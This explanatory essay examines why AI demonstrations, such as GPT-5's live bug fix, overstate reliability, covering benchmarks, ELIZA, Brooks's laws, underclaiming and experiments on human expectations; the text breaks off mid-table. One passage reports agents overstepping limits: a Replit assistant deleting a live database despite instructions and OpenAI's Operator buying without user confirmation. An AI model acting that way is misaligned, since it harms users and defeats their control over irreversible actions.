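# The gap between what AI language systems demonstrate and what they can reliably do

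## What a demonstration shows and what must be inferred

An AI language system is a program built around a language model, a neural network that learns from very large amounts of text to produce text of its own, including computer code. Such systems write software, answer examination questions and prove theorems. Most people form their opinion of one by watching it succeed at something in a company's presentation, their own conversations with it or a published test. An observed success like this is a demonstration. The observer usually also wants to know whether the system will succeed next week, on other material, in ordinary work. The demonstration does not settle that, so the observer has to infer it.

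### A bug fix on stage

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched its model GPT-5 in a live broadcast. Michael Truell, chief executive of the code-editor company Cursor, asked the model to fix a real fault in OpenAI's Python library, the package through which programmers call OpenAI's models. Users were having trouble uploading PDF files, and a report of the problem had been open for three weeks, according to Coconote's transcript of the event. Truell pasted the report into Cursor. GPT-5 drew up a plan, searched the library, read some files and traced the problem to the label that tells a server what type of file it is receiving. It then added new methods and changed existing code. The presenters said the change "looks roughly correct" and agreed to merge it into the official library after the show.

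The audience saw a model find a plausible cause of a fault in a large body of code within minutes, without anyone pointing it to the right file. They did not see the repaired library upload a PDF, and nobody mentioned testing this fix, although another presenter had earlier described the model building and testing its repair of a different bug. The audience also did not see any other attempts at the same fault, or the faults that the organisers considered but did not choose.

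Three and a half months later, the software blogger tymscar found the report still open and the fix unmerged. The blogger allows that priorities may have shifted or that the fix may have needed more work. The fix may still be correct, and the delay is better evidence about OpenAI's follow-up than about GPT-5. But nobody could tell from the broadcast whether the model had fixed the bug, and that remains unknown.

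*Performance* is what a system does on a particular occasion, here GPT-5's searching and editing that day. *Competence* is the general ability that an observer infers from performance, here something like "it can fix bugs". *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* recounts that the psychologist Chaz Firestone drew this distinction for comparisons between people and machines, because the way a tester sets a task can make performance a poor guide to competence. GPT-5 was working as an *agent*, a language model that acts in steps through tools such as a file search or a code editor. Cursor supplied the *scaffold*, the software that gives the model those tools and runs its steps. The audience therefore watched GPT-5 and Cursor together, and the same model might have done better or worse in another scaffold.

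### Four inferences from one success

Someone watching the launch might have concluded that GPT-5 would fix this bug again if asked. A bolder viewer might have concluded that it would also fix the bug if it were described differently, and similar bugs too, that it could do everything a maintainer does with such reports, or that a company could let it do that job unsupervised. Each conclusion depends on different assumptions.

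For the success to repeat, the agent's success rate on this very task has to be high. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can lead to a different plan and a different patch. One success is weak evidence about the rate. An agent that fixes the bug nine times in ten will give a good show 90% of the time, and an agent that fixes it every other time will give one 50% of the time, so a single good show favours the better agent by odds of less than two to one. Selection weakens the evidence further. If organisers rehearse several tasks and keep those that work, the audience sees a success whichever agent it is watching. (At the same launch a presenter showed a castle game that the model had generated beforehand, to save time. Nothing said on stage settles whether anyone had rehearsed the PDF bug.)

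The agent can be expected to succeed at similar tasks only if its success did not depend on incidental details, such as the wording of the report or the layout of the files. Another user might have complained that the server rejects attachments, without mentioning PDFs. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one customer who writes "end my plan" and another who writes "cancel my subscription". A human clerk would hardly notice the difference, but a tester has to check whether an agent treats the two requests alike. The launch demonstration covered only one bug, described in one way.

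The step to the whole job is longer than it looks, because a maintainer needs a change to do more than fix the symptom. It should also leave other functions intact, follow the project's conventions and be readable by the next person. There is direct evidence on this step. SWE-bench Verified is a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing AI systems. Its 500 tasks come from real fault reports in open-source projects. According to Epoch AI, the model receives the fault report and the code as it stood before the fix, then writes a patch. An *automated grader*, a program that marks answers as pass or fail without human judgement, then runs two sets of tests: those that failed because of the fault and should now pass, and those that passed before and should still pass. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* reported that GPT-5 scored 74.9%.

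For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers from three of those projects to review 296 AI-written patches without knowing who or what had written them. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the grader. That figure allows for the reviewers' own considerable inconsistency. They accepted only 68% of a set of human patches that the projects had merged. Some of their objections concerned style, but others were more serious, such as that a patch broke other code or did not solve the reported problem. The patches came from five models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5. The comparison is hard on the agents in one respect, since each had a single attempt and could not respond to a reviewer's comments, as a human contributor would. For the PDF bug, the whole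 job included testing, review and merging, and it was still unfinished in November 2025.

An organisation can use the agent unsupervised only if the agent's failures are rare enough, mild enough or easy enough to catch to be tolerable. The broadcast gave no evidence on whether they are, because two experts on stage followed every step and could have stopped the agent at any point. The harm from a failure depends on the action. A patch that fails to fix PDF uploads leaves users no worse off, but one that also breaks uploads of other files would affect every program that relies on the library. Rabanser and colleagues list worse cases: an AI assistant from the coding company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation. These incidents show that such failures occur, but not how often.

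### "Can do it" and "does it dependably"

After GPT-5 fixed another bug at the same launch, a presenter called the fix "just one example" and said that the model "stays reliable on difficult coding tasks". The presenter had used the model for some weeks and may have had good grounds for saying so. The example was not one of them, because a single fix can show only that the model is able to fix such a bug, not how reliably it does so.

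*Capability* is what a system can do under some achievable conditions, whether or not it does so every time. *Reliability* is how dependably it does the required task under stated conditions of use. A single confirmed success establishes a capability, provided the system worked out the answer and did not repeat one from its training data. Failures rarely disprove a capability, since a better prompt, a better tool or a few more attempts might have brought success. Trying to get a model's best performance in this way is called *elicitation*. METR does not treat the maintainers' refusals as proof of a limit on what the agents can do, because better prompting might well have fixed many of the faults.

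A reliability claim is about how often a system succeeds. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, starts from the definition that engineers use for other equipment: the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. Evidence of reliability has to come from many trials that resemble the intended use. Suppose a company wants 95% confidence that an agent fails on fewer than one task in a hundred. If the test tasks are independent draws from the company's own work, the agent needs to complete about 300 in a row without failure.

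The phrase "the company's own work" matters, because the same system can be reliable for one user and unreliable for another. In a simplified form of Zhao's account, the chance of failure on the next task is

P(failure) = Σ p(x) · f(x),

where p(x) is the share of a user's tasks that are of type x, and f(x) is the rate at which the system fails on that type. Take an agent that fails on 5% of small, self-contained bugs and on 60% of bugs that run through several parts of a program (the figures are invented). A team whose bugs are nine-tenths small will see it fail on 10.5% of tasks. A team whose bugs are three-tenths small will see it fail on 43.5%. Both could have watched the same demonstration, and both could read the same benchmark score.

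Average accuracy also cannot distinguish an agent that always fails on the same tasks from one that fails equally often but at random, as Rabanser and colleagues point out. If both fail on one task in five, users of the predictable agent can learn which tasks to do themselves, while users of the erratic one have to check everything. The erratic agent has about an 11% chance of completing ten tasks in a row without a failure. Rabanser and colleagues therefore treat reliability as independent of capability, since a modest system may be more dependable within its limits than a very capable one.

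Counting known failures measures reliability no better than counting successes does. Zhao recalls a study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the observed faults were of a kind that appeared, on average, once in roughly 5,000 years of use. A program could contain many such faults and still serve its users well. A collection of absurd chatbot mistakes has the same weakness as a polished launch event, because neither includes the number of ordinary attempts behind it.

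### Why the inference works for people

People constantly draw all four inferences about one another, and they are usually right. A driving examiner watches a candidate for a short time on a few roads, then licenses that person to drive on motorways and in snow, which the test did not cover. The test is a poor sample of driving, but it works because the examiner already knows a lot about human drivers, including that someone who handles a busy junction calmly will very probably recognise a stop sign from an unusual angle. Similarly, a programmer who can trace a file-type error through an unfamiliar library almost certainly understands the same complaint worded differently, knows that fixes need testing, and would not delete a database after being told plainly to leave it alone. These abilities occur together because people acquire them together, through similar bodies, schooling and jobs.

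Language models acquire their abilities differently from people, so abilities that usually occur together in people may not occur together in a model. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell makes this point in *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, and adds that exams designed for people rest on hidden assumptions, such as that the candidate has not memorised large parts of the internet. A bar exam tests a small part of what a lawyer needs, and examiners infer the rest from what they know about law graduates. That knowledge may not apply to a model, in which case the same mark supports a much weaker conclusion.

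Strong results on some tasks and failures on others that people think similar or easier are usually called *jaggedness*. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) traces the phrase "jagged intelligence" to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Researchers had already described a "jagged technological frontier" after a 2023 field experiment in which AI improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that looked much the same. A current example comes from *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of questions that are easy for people. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The answer is four, and models from several leading companies get it wrong.

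Human abilities are uneven too, but nobody is surprised when a fine surgeon is a hopeless cook, because everyone knows roughly which human abilities go together. Jaggedness depends partly on what observers expect, and it causes practical problems because users do not know where the weaknesses are. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) argues in economic terms that a model with very good average performance can still be hard to use productively if its users cannot tell which tasks it handles well.

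AI systems now succeed at some very hard problems but still fail some easy ones. Kelly and colleagues contrast their easy questions, about things such as mugs and neon signs, with a gold-medal performance at the world finals of the ICPC, a programming contest for university teams, and with AI-assisted, formally verified progress in 2026 on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The five best models answered the easy questions correctly 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When a model had to be right on every repeated try and every close variant of a question, the average fell to 85.8%. Each family of questions grew from one that at least one model had already failed, so the figures reveal weak spots but cannot give an error rate for daily work. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models as agents, released over two years, and found that large gains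 in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "evaluation gap" for the tendency of systems to do better in controlled tests than in real conditions.

### What imagination adds

A demonstration shows only some of the cases a system will face, so anyone judging its dependability must infer how it would handle the rest. This inference is unavoidable, because nobody can test an agent on every bug it will meet, and a person who refused to go beyond the observed cases could never decide whether to use it. People can overestimate or underestimate a system this way. A viewer of the launch who pictured GPT-5 resolving bug reports all night on its own probably overestimated what it could do in 2025.

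Observers can just as easily underestimate a system. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites work by Hu and Frank showing that incidental demands of a task can hide what a model can do. An agent might correctly identify the cause of the PDF fault but still fail because it mishandles an unfamiliar editing tool. Someone who saw only the failed patch would conclude that the agent could not diagnose bugs.

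Low estimates also go out of date. The website for SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 trick questions and everyday reasoning problems, used to state that ordinary people outscored every model tested. The human average, from nine participants, was 83.7%. The claim may well have been right about the models of its day, but anyone who took it as a lasting fact about language models was making an assumption about models that did not yet exist. By November 2026 the SimpleBench team had struck out the claim.

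## The argument that observers supply much of the apparent competence

People credited computer programs with competence they lacked long before language models existed. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, described ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations in English. It contained almost no information about the world, yet some users were sure they were talking to a person. Later critics have argued that users of far more powerful systems make a similar mistake, and that they supply much of the competence they see.

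### ELIZA and its users

ELIZA searched each sentence for words on a list of keywords and chose the one with the highest rank. Each keyword came with rules for cutting up the sentence and rules for building a reply from the pieces. Weizenbaum (1966) gives the example "It seems that you hate me". One rule for the keyword "you" matches any sentence in which "you" is followed later by "me", and it cuts this one into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". Another rule puts "hate" into a stock frame to produce "What makes you think I hate you". The program would treat "admire" the same way, because no step depends on what the verb means. When a sentence contained no keyword, ELIZA typed a stock remark such as "Please go on" or went back to something the user had typed earlier. The largest list Weizenbaum had tried held about 50 keywords.

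The specimen conversation in the paper shows how much a reader can find in the output. The user typed "Well, my boyfriend made me come here", and ELIZA returned the sentence without the "Well" and with the pronouns swapped. Later the user mentioned a father who was afraid of everybody and, when prompted for what else came to mind, typed "Bullies". The program's reply was a question about whether that had anything to do with the boyfriend having made the user come. "Bullies" was not a keyword. For such inputs, ELIZA kept a queue of earlier sentences containing the word "my" and put a stock phrase in front of one of them. A reader who sees a therapist's insight in the reply is supplying the link between the bullies in the family and the boyfriend.

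Weizenbaum chose the role of a psychotherapist for ELIZA because a therapist can get away with seeming to know nothing. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the psychiatrist has a reason for asking. Patients also assume that the psychiatrist has background knowledge and can reason. Weizenbaum wrote that, with ELIZA, these assumptions were "the speaker's contribution to the conversation". The sociologist Sherry Turkle later noticed that many users also helped the program by avoiding questions they knew would confuse it and giving it sentences it could handle.

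This tendency is now called the *ELIZA effect*. Weizenbaum reported that some subjects were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. Because he gave no numbers, his report shows that the effect occurs but not how common it is. He also thought the effect had limits. A speaker will explain away a partner's odd replies for a while, but as the excuses pile up, the speaker's whole image of the partner may collapse. He proposed that drawing valid conclusions from what one is told is a better test of understanding than keeping a conversation going. ELIZA could not pass this test because it discarded nearly everything users typed.

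### Wishful names and first steps

Most of ELIZA's users had not worked on the program. Ten years after ELIZA, the AI researcher Drew McDermott accused programmers of fooling themselves, in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), though he allowed that most of his colleagues were responsible people. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes the best-known passage, on "wishful mnemonics". A mnemonic here is a name that reminds a programmer what a piece of code is for. A researcher who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what needs to be proved. McDermott suggested renaming the loop "G0034" and seeing whether anyone still believed that it implemented some part of understanding.

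The renamed program would behave as before, so any drop in people's opinion of it would show how much the name had contributed. Mitchell finds the same habit in the names of benchmarks. When a model beats the human score on a test with "reading comprehension" in its title, newspapers report that computers read better than people, although the test covers only a narrow version of reading. According to a summary by Ireson-Paine, McDermott also criticized researchers who find the faults in version I of a program and then act as though they had written version II, which exists only in their imagination.

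The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised what people inferred about the future. Borrowing a term from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, Dreyfus described a "first-step fallacy": the belief that AI research has been moving along a continuous road towards intelligence, so that any improvement, however trivial, counts as progress. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. There was plenty to criticise. A review of Dreyfus's book in The New York Review of Books noted numerous cases in which small early successes had led to overconfidence. Mitchell recalls that in the 1960s Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, expected machines to do any work a person could do within twenty years. (Forecasters who extend a measured trend have more to go on, since they have several points on the line and the monkey's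 admirer has one.)

But some first steps do lead to the larger goal, and it can be hard to tell at the time which ones will. In 1958 the US Navy demonstrated the perceptron, a simple learning machine, and the New York Times reported that the Navy expected it to walk, talk, see, write and be conscious of its existence. Mitchell cites this as an early case of overconfidence, and it was an absurd forecast for the near future. Yet the perceptron was a rudimentary precursor of the neural networks that now talk, write and interpret pictures. Dreyfus's argument shows that an early success is weak evidence for an approach, but it cannot show that the approach is wrong.

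### Performance and competence

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, pointed out in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (2015) that dozens of laptop chess programs outranked every human player who had ever lived. None of them could explain why a certain kind of move is good, or teach a pupil except by playing against them, though people expect a champion to be able to do both. His other example was software that correctly labelled a photograph as a baby with a stuffed toy. A person who can do that can also say where the baby is in the picture, and would never mistake a grotesque collage of baby parts for a baby, but the software of the time could.

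Brooks's essay *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (MIT Technology Review, 2017) adds the example of a photo of people playing Frisbee. Anyone who can tell what the photo shows can also say roughly how far a Frisbee flies and whether a person can eat one. The image-labelling programs of 2017 could not answer any questions.

Brooks later turned this into a "first law" in *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*. When an AI system performs a task, observers immediately estimate its competence in areas that seem related, and the estimate is usually far too high. The second law is that most successful AI systems have a person somewhere in the loop whose intelligence "smooths the edges". For example, a search engine can return a mixture of good and bad results because the user picks out the good ones. People in the loop therefore supply some of the competence themselves, but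 may credit the system with all of it.

The word "usually" in the first law makes it a claim about frequency. Brooks supports it with well-chosen cases and experience from a long career, but not with a count of how often it holds. A collection of this kind would leave out cases in which people expected too little of a machine.

Chaz Firestone's *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020) uses the same two terms to warn against the opposite mistake, overlooking a competence that a test fails to reveal. Firestone calls for "species-fair" comparisons, in which people and machines work under similar constraints. Some doctored images, for example, fool an image classifier through changes too faint for people to see. People get these images right partly because they cannot see the changes, so the comparison measures eyesight as well as understanding.

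Melanie Mitchell's 2026 essay in The Yale Review gives another reason to expect misjudgments in both directions. Psychologists who study babies and animals cannot assume that their subjects solve a problem the way an adult would, so they spend years learning to design control experiments. Mitchell argues that AI researchers have not generally adopted such methods. She gives the example of a neural network that classified photographs of skin lesions very accurately, but was more likely to classify a lesion as malignant if the picture contained a ruler, because rulers often appeared beside malignant lesions. The network might therefore do worse on pictures without rulers, while a dermatologist with the same score probably would not.

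### The argument, premise by premise

These authors did not set out to build a single argument, but their points fit together as follows.

1. An observer sees an AI system succeed at a task.
2. Among people, success at that task usually goes with a wider set of abilities.
3. The observer applies this human pattern to the system and credits it with the wider set.
4. AI systems come by their successes differently, so the human pattern is a poor guide to them.
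5. The system in fact lacks much of the wider set.
6. Therefore much of the competence that the observer sees in the system is the observer's own addition.

The third premise is about observers and the fifth is about machines. Writers on both sides often confuse the two, but the third can be true while the fifth is false. If observers extend human patterns to machines, and those patterns are a poor guide, then the observers' beliefs lack support, but those beliefs could still be true.

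Brooks's Frisbee photo is an example. Someone who watched a program label the photo in 2017 and inferred that it could say whether a Frisbee is edible was wrong. The same inference about a chatbot describing the photo in 2026 is right, since chatbots now answer such questions easily. Only the machine changed, not the observer's reasoning, so the fifth premise always needs a date and the name of a system. The fourth premise may hold for much longer, because each new system can have its own odd pattern of strengths.

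Applying human patterns to models can also make people expect too little. A person who cannot count the coffee mugs in a picture is unlikely to be a good mathematician, so an observer who applies that pattern to a model that miscounts mugs will conclude that the model is bad at mathematics. The third premise therefore predicts errors in both directions, while Brooks's first law predicts that most errors will be overestimates. Whether most are overestimates depends on what observers happen to see and how good the machines are.

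### The claim about machines in 2026

Brooks has stated the fifth premise most strongly for language models. In *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots*, he argues that people expect fluent machines to reason and to tell true statements from false ones because fluent speakers usually can. But the models, he writes, have "only the ability to predict likely next words". In his essay on the three laws, he says that they "do not reason, by any reasonable definition of reason".

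Research mathematics is a hard test of that statement. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that had been open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported them in a post of November 2026, "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen". The conjecture concerns two quantities that one can compute from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), they are

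determinant = ad − bc,  permanent = ad + bc.

The determinant and the permanent of a table with n rows and n columns are both sums of n! products, each of which takes one number from every row and every column. They are the same except that half the products in the determinant carry a minus sign. At 20 rows there are about 2.4 quintillion products, but the minus signs let a standard method compute the determinant in a few thousand operations without writing them out. Nobody had found a comparable shortcut for the permanent, and the proofs establish that none exists, because the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any polynomial in n.

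The systems cannot have copied this from their training data, because there was no proof to copy. A generous reader cannot have supplied missing steps either, as a reader of ELIZA's transcript could by connecting the bullies to the boyfriend. Both proofs have versions in Lean, a program that checks each step against the rules of logic and rejects any proof with a gap. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the conjecture, but that is a far smaller job than proving it. The proofs also meet Weizenbaum's standard for understanding, at least within mathematics, because they draw valid conclusions from given premises.

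If reasoning means reaching new conclusions by valid steps, then AI language systems now reason at the level of research, and the claim that they cannot reason at all is false. Brooks could fall back on his other claim in the same essay, that the models are not doing what humans do when they reason. That may well be true, but it is a claim about how the models work and doesn't help predict which tasks they will fail. Brooks warned that calling the models' work "reasoning" leads to gross failures in predicting how well the technology will perform, but in this case a forecaster who accepted his denial would have made the worse prediction.

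The description of a language model as a next-word predictor has a similar weakness. It is accurate about the form of the output, which appears piece by piece, and about the first stage of training, but Mitchell notes in The Yale Review that developers then put models through a good deal of further training. The description also gives little indication of how much computation goes into choosing each word. Mitchell cites Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who argues that to predict text well a network has to learn about the world that the text describes. She contrasts this with Yann LeCun and Jacob Browning's view that a system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence. The VP ≠ VNP proofs do not settle this disagreement, because human intelligence includes much more than proving theorems, but they do show that "it cannot do research mathematics" does not follow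 from "it predicts words".

The proofs are much weaker evidence of dependability, because an automatic checker filters out failed attempts. Suppose, for illustration, that a system finds a valid proof in only one attempt out of a hundred. In 500 independent attempts, it has a 99% chance of finding at least one. If a company used a system with the same success rate to answer customers' letters, it would send out 99 bad replies for every good one unless somebody checked them all first. Readers also cannot tell from the announcement of a proof how many other problems the system tried and failed to solve.

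Skill at proofs also does not guarantee skill at easier tasks. The best models still got some of Kelly and colleagues' easy questions wrong. Someone who hears about the VP ≠ VNP result and concludes that the system can surely be left to count mugs is again applying the human pattern. Few people would have guessed that a system able to settle a question from the 1970s might need checking on such a simple task. The mathematical results therefore refute the fifth premise in the sweeping form that Brooks gave it, but they support the fourth.

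### The case against the sceptics

Sceptics have made mistakes too. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) collects cases in which researchers implied that the best systems were much weaker than they were, a pattern Bowman calls *underclaiming*. One case starts from a sound result. In 2017 Jia and Liang altered passages in a reading test in ways that gave people no trouble but caused the leading models to answer wrongly. On one version of the altered test, the best model they studied scored 39 out of 100, against 81 on the original. By 2019 a newer model scored 69 on the same version, but later papers still cited the 2017 result as a fact about "current deep learning systems".

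The newer model still lost 20 points on the altered passages, so the original criticism still partly applied. Bowman complains that readers could not tell how much. This problem was made worse because research lagged behind new models. Bowman sampled ten papers on the weaknesses of language models from a 2021 conference. None examined a model released after the summer of 2019, and half looked only at BERT, from 2018. On one test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while its successor DeBERTa scored 96%. Anyone who read the literature as a whole would have compared the successes of the newest systems with the failures of much older ones.

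Tests can also understate ability by design. Some researchers ask people to find questions that a particular model gets wrong, then build a test from only those questions. That model scores zero however good it is, and similar models will score badly too. Bowman adds that people often disagree about the right answer to a question about language, so one could build a test of this kind on which a careful human would score zero.

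Bowman also discusses an argument from principle, made by Bender and Koller in 2020, that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, if "meaning" is the relation between language and the world outside it. Bowman accepts the argument under that definition, but denies that it predicts how well a model will translate or answer questions. Other researchers cited it as though it did. Brooks's denial that language models reason is easy to misuse in the same way, because readers can mistake a remark about what reasoning is for a prediction about what the models will get wrong.

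Underclaiming can do practical harm. Researchers who worry about a biased hiring system may be tempted to tell its operator that the system does not understand language. The operator sees every day that the system does what the company wants, so he or she stops trusting the researchers and ignores their correct warning about the bias. Bowman also fears that a society that underrates current systems will fail to prepare for stronger ones. He still regards hype as real and harmful, and he does not try to measure which error is more common.

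Weizenbaum had already described another source of low estimates in the opening lines of the ELIZA paper. Weizenbaum wrote that once someone explains how a clever program works, its magic crumbles. The observer thinks "I could have written that" and moves the program from the shelf marked "intelligent" to the one for curios. People now speak of the *AI effect*, the tendency to stop counting an achievement as a sign of intelligence once a machine has managed it. If observers discount every success as soon as someone explains it, no success can count in a machine's favour.

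An explanation of how a machine works is a good reason to lower one's estimate of its abilities if it correctly predicts failures. Otherwise it may only remove the sense of wonder. Weizenbaum wanted his readers to think less of ELIZA, and they were right to, because a program that keeps almost nothing a user types cannot draw conclusions from it. Brooks's account of chess programs also meets this standard, because a program that finds moves by searching through millions of positions cannot explain to a pupil why a move is good. "It only predicts the next word" does not meet it, because people have used the phrase to rule out abilities that models turned out to have.

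Some sceptics have failed to imagine what a program could do. Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, attacked Dreyfus at length and often rudely in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), accusing him of treating his own inability to think of a method as evidence that no method existed. Dreyfus had argued, for example, that a computer would take too long to find an item in a long list, as if it had to look at every item in turn. But ELIZA already calculated from a word's spelling where the word would be in its dictionary, if it was there at all, and looked only in that place. Dreyfus had also belittled chess programs, and one beat him while his paper was in press.

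Papert thought that people underrate computers partly because they overrate themselves. They call their own behaviour "infinitely variable", picture a program as a short list of rigid instructions, and conclude that the gap can't be bridged. Papert was not neutral, since he was defending his own field and his friends, including Simon, whose twenty-year forecast failed badly. Dreyfus was right that AI would take much longer than its leaders promised, but he had no good grounds for saying where it would stop, as Papert pointed out.

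Brooks has acknowledged the same danger. Backpropagation, the learning method behind modern neural networks, took thirty years to grow into deep learning. Brooks wrote in 2015 that many researchers during that time were wrongly sure it had no future. His 2017 essay in MIT Technology Review says that people are probably underestimating what AI will do in the long term, even as they overestimate what it will do soon.

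### Telling the two errors apart

Evidence can settle which error an observer is making if the disputed claim has observable consequences, but an argument about imagination cannot. McDermott's renaming test is a good start, and it works on dismissive language too. "It understands the contract" and "it is just autocomplete" both sound like explanations. Replacing each with a neutral label leaves a question about tasks, such as whether the system can find the clause that lets the tenant leave early, and whether it still can when the contract has a different layout. If two people agree on the answers to all such questions and still disagree about whether the system "really" understands, they disagree about something other than what it can do.

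Successes and failures call for different checks. After a success, the tester looks for a shortcut the system may have used and removes it, for example by cropping the rulers out of pictures of skin lesions. If the system then fails, the observer had overestimated its ability. After a failure, the tester removes any obstacle unrelated to the ability in question, such as an unfamiliar tool or a confusing instruction. If the system then succeeds, the observer had underestimated it. In practice, people tend to check only the results they dislike. Enthusiasts rewrite the prompt after every failure and sceptics look for contamination after every success, so both gather evidence that confirms what they already believed.

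Reports of failure also need more detail than they usually get. Bowman proposes that anyone who describes a model's failure should say what kind of model it was, whether much better ones exist, and whether the test was designed to trick it. The rule deliberately leaves out successes because reports of failure go out of date faster, as developers try to keep successes from one generation of models to the next and get rid of failures.

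Brooks would probably object that this assumes a limited supply of failures. His third law is that an AI system in an open setting, such as a public road, meets a long tail of special cases that take decades to discover and fix. If so, developers can repair every published failure and users will still run into new ones. A tester could compare the two views by giving each new model both the tasks that defeated its predecessor and fresh tasks from the same kind of work. If Bowman is right, the failure rates on the two sets should fall together, whereas if Brooks is right, the rate on the fresh tasks should fall much more slowly.

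The most direct evidence comes from predictions that observers make in advance. After watching a demonstration, an observer writes down the chance that the system will succeed at each of several related tasks, and a tester then measures how often it does. If qᵢ is the predicted success rate on task i and rᵢ the measured one, the average of qᵢ − rᵢ is positive for someone who overestimated the system and negative for someone who underestimated it. But the average can hide errors that cancel out. An observer who predicts 80% for two tasks on which the system scores 99% and 61% has an average error of zero, despite being wrong by 19 points on each. With a system as uneven as a current language model, that kind of error may matter more than general optimism or pessimism, because it leads the observer to trust work that should be checked and spend time checking work that is reliable. Such predictions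 would show whether Brooks's "usually" is right, and researchers have begun to collect them from ordinary users.

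## Experiments on how people extrapolate from AI answers

Several research teams have asked people to predict how an AI system would do on a task and then checked the predictions. These experiments test the sceptics' third premise, that observers apply human patterns to machines, and the claim in Brooks's first law that observers usually expect too much.

### What people infer from one answer

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 judgements from paid volunteers online. Each participant read a question and estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer it correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a second question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two benchmarks: MMLU, which has exam-style questions on subjects from law to mathematics, and BIG-Bench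 Hard, a set of puzzles meant to be hard for language models.

The *human generalization function* describes how a person who has seen an AI model answer one question revises their estimate of the chance that it will answer another correctly. If b(x) is the person's initial estimate for question x, and b(x | x′) is their estimate after seeing the model's answer to question x′, the revision is b(x | x′) − b(x).

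For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not revise their expectations at all. A correct answer about a television sitcom, for instance, does little to change what people expect of a model's arithmetic. To find pairs that did prompt revisions, the researchers ran the survey in seven stages. After each stage they trained BERT, a language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's minds, and they drew most of the next stage's questions from the pairs it selected. The full set of judgements therefore contains far more revisions than a random sample would.

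The trained predictor reached an *AUC* of 0.81. The AUC is the chance that the predictor gives a random pair of questions that changed people's beliefs a higher score than a random pair that did not, so guessing would give 0.5 and perfect ranking 1. A simpler predictor that used only whether the model had answered the first question correctly reached 0.60, and one that also used whether both questions came from the same task reached 0.69. People evidently share ideas about which abilities go together, and those ideas are more specific than subject labels.

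People were more likely to revise their view of a model after a wrong answer than after a right one. The predictor's average estimate of the chance of a revision was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. If a model correctly answers a basic question about colours, people hardly change their view of its ability in chemistry, but they are more likely to change it if the model gets the colour question wrong. These participants were more cautious than the observers Brooks describes, but they were judging single quiz answers, which are much less impressive than a model repairing a large program on stage.

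### How a better model can give worse results

People who decide where to use a model also decide which questions it will get. Vafa and colleagues illustrate the consequences with two imaginary models. Model 1 answers every arithmetic question correctly and no other questions. Model 2 correctly answers every question on arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but fails every question on single-variable calculus, which students normally learn before multivariable calculus.

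Suppose a user has 100 questions each on arithmetic, easier calculus and advanced calculus. The user tries model 1, correctly concludes that it can do only arithmetic, and gives it only the arithmetic questions. It scores 100%. The user then sees model 2 succeed at arithmetic and advanced calculus, wrongly assumes that it can do the easier calculus too, and gives it all 300 questions. It gets 200 right and scores 67%, although it can answer every question that model 1 can, plus 100 more.

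Whether the user is worse off with model 2 depends on the penalty for errors. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses c points, the user earns 100 points with model 1 and 200 − 100c with model 2. Model 2 is therefore better if c is less than 1 and worse if c is more than 1. A user who found the gap in model 2's abilities would earn 200 points whatever the penalty.

Vafa and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If one model gets right every question that another gets right, and neither is always right or always wrong, then there is a way of choosing questions for each that gives the stronger model the lower score. For example, a user could send the stronger model only questions that it fails. The practical issue is whether people's actual beliefs lead them to choose questions in a similar way.

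The researchers compared people's beliefs about whether a model would answer correctly with the answers of eight models, including GPT-4. Their measure gives credit for expecting right answers and doubting wrong ones. The credit is b, the person's belief that the model would be right, if the model is right, and α(1 − b) if it is wrong, where α sets how much wrong answers count compared with right ones. The researchers divide the total credit by the largest possible total, so a perfect score is 1.

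Each value of α sets a confidence threshold for using the model. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses α points, relying on the model is worthwhile when b − α(1 − b) ≥ 0, or b ≥ α/(1 + α), where b is the user's confidence that the model will answer correctly. The user needs to be at least 50% confident when α = 1 and at least 99% confident when α = 99, a level someone might want before acting on medical advice. Four of the eight models scored as follows.

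| Model | 50% threshold | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
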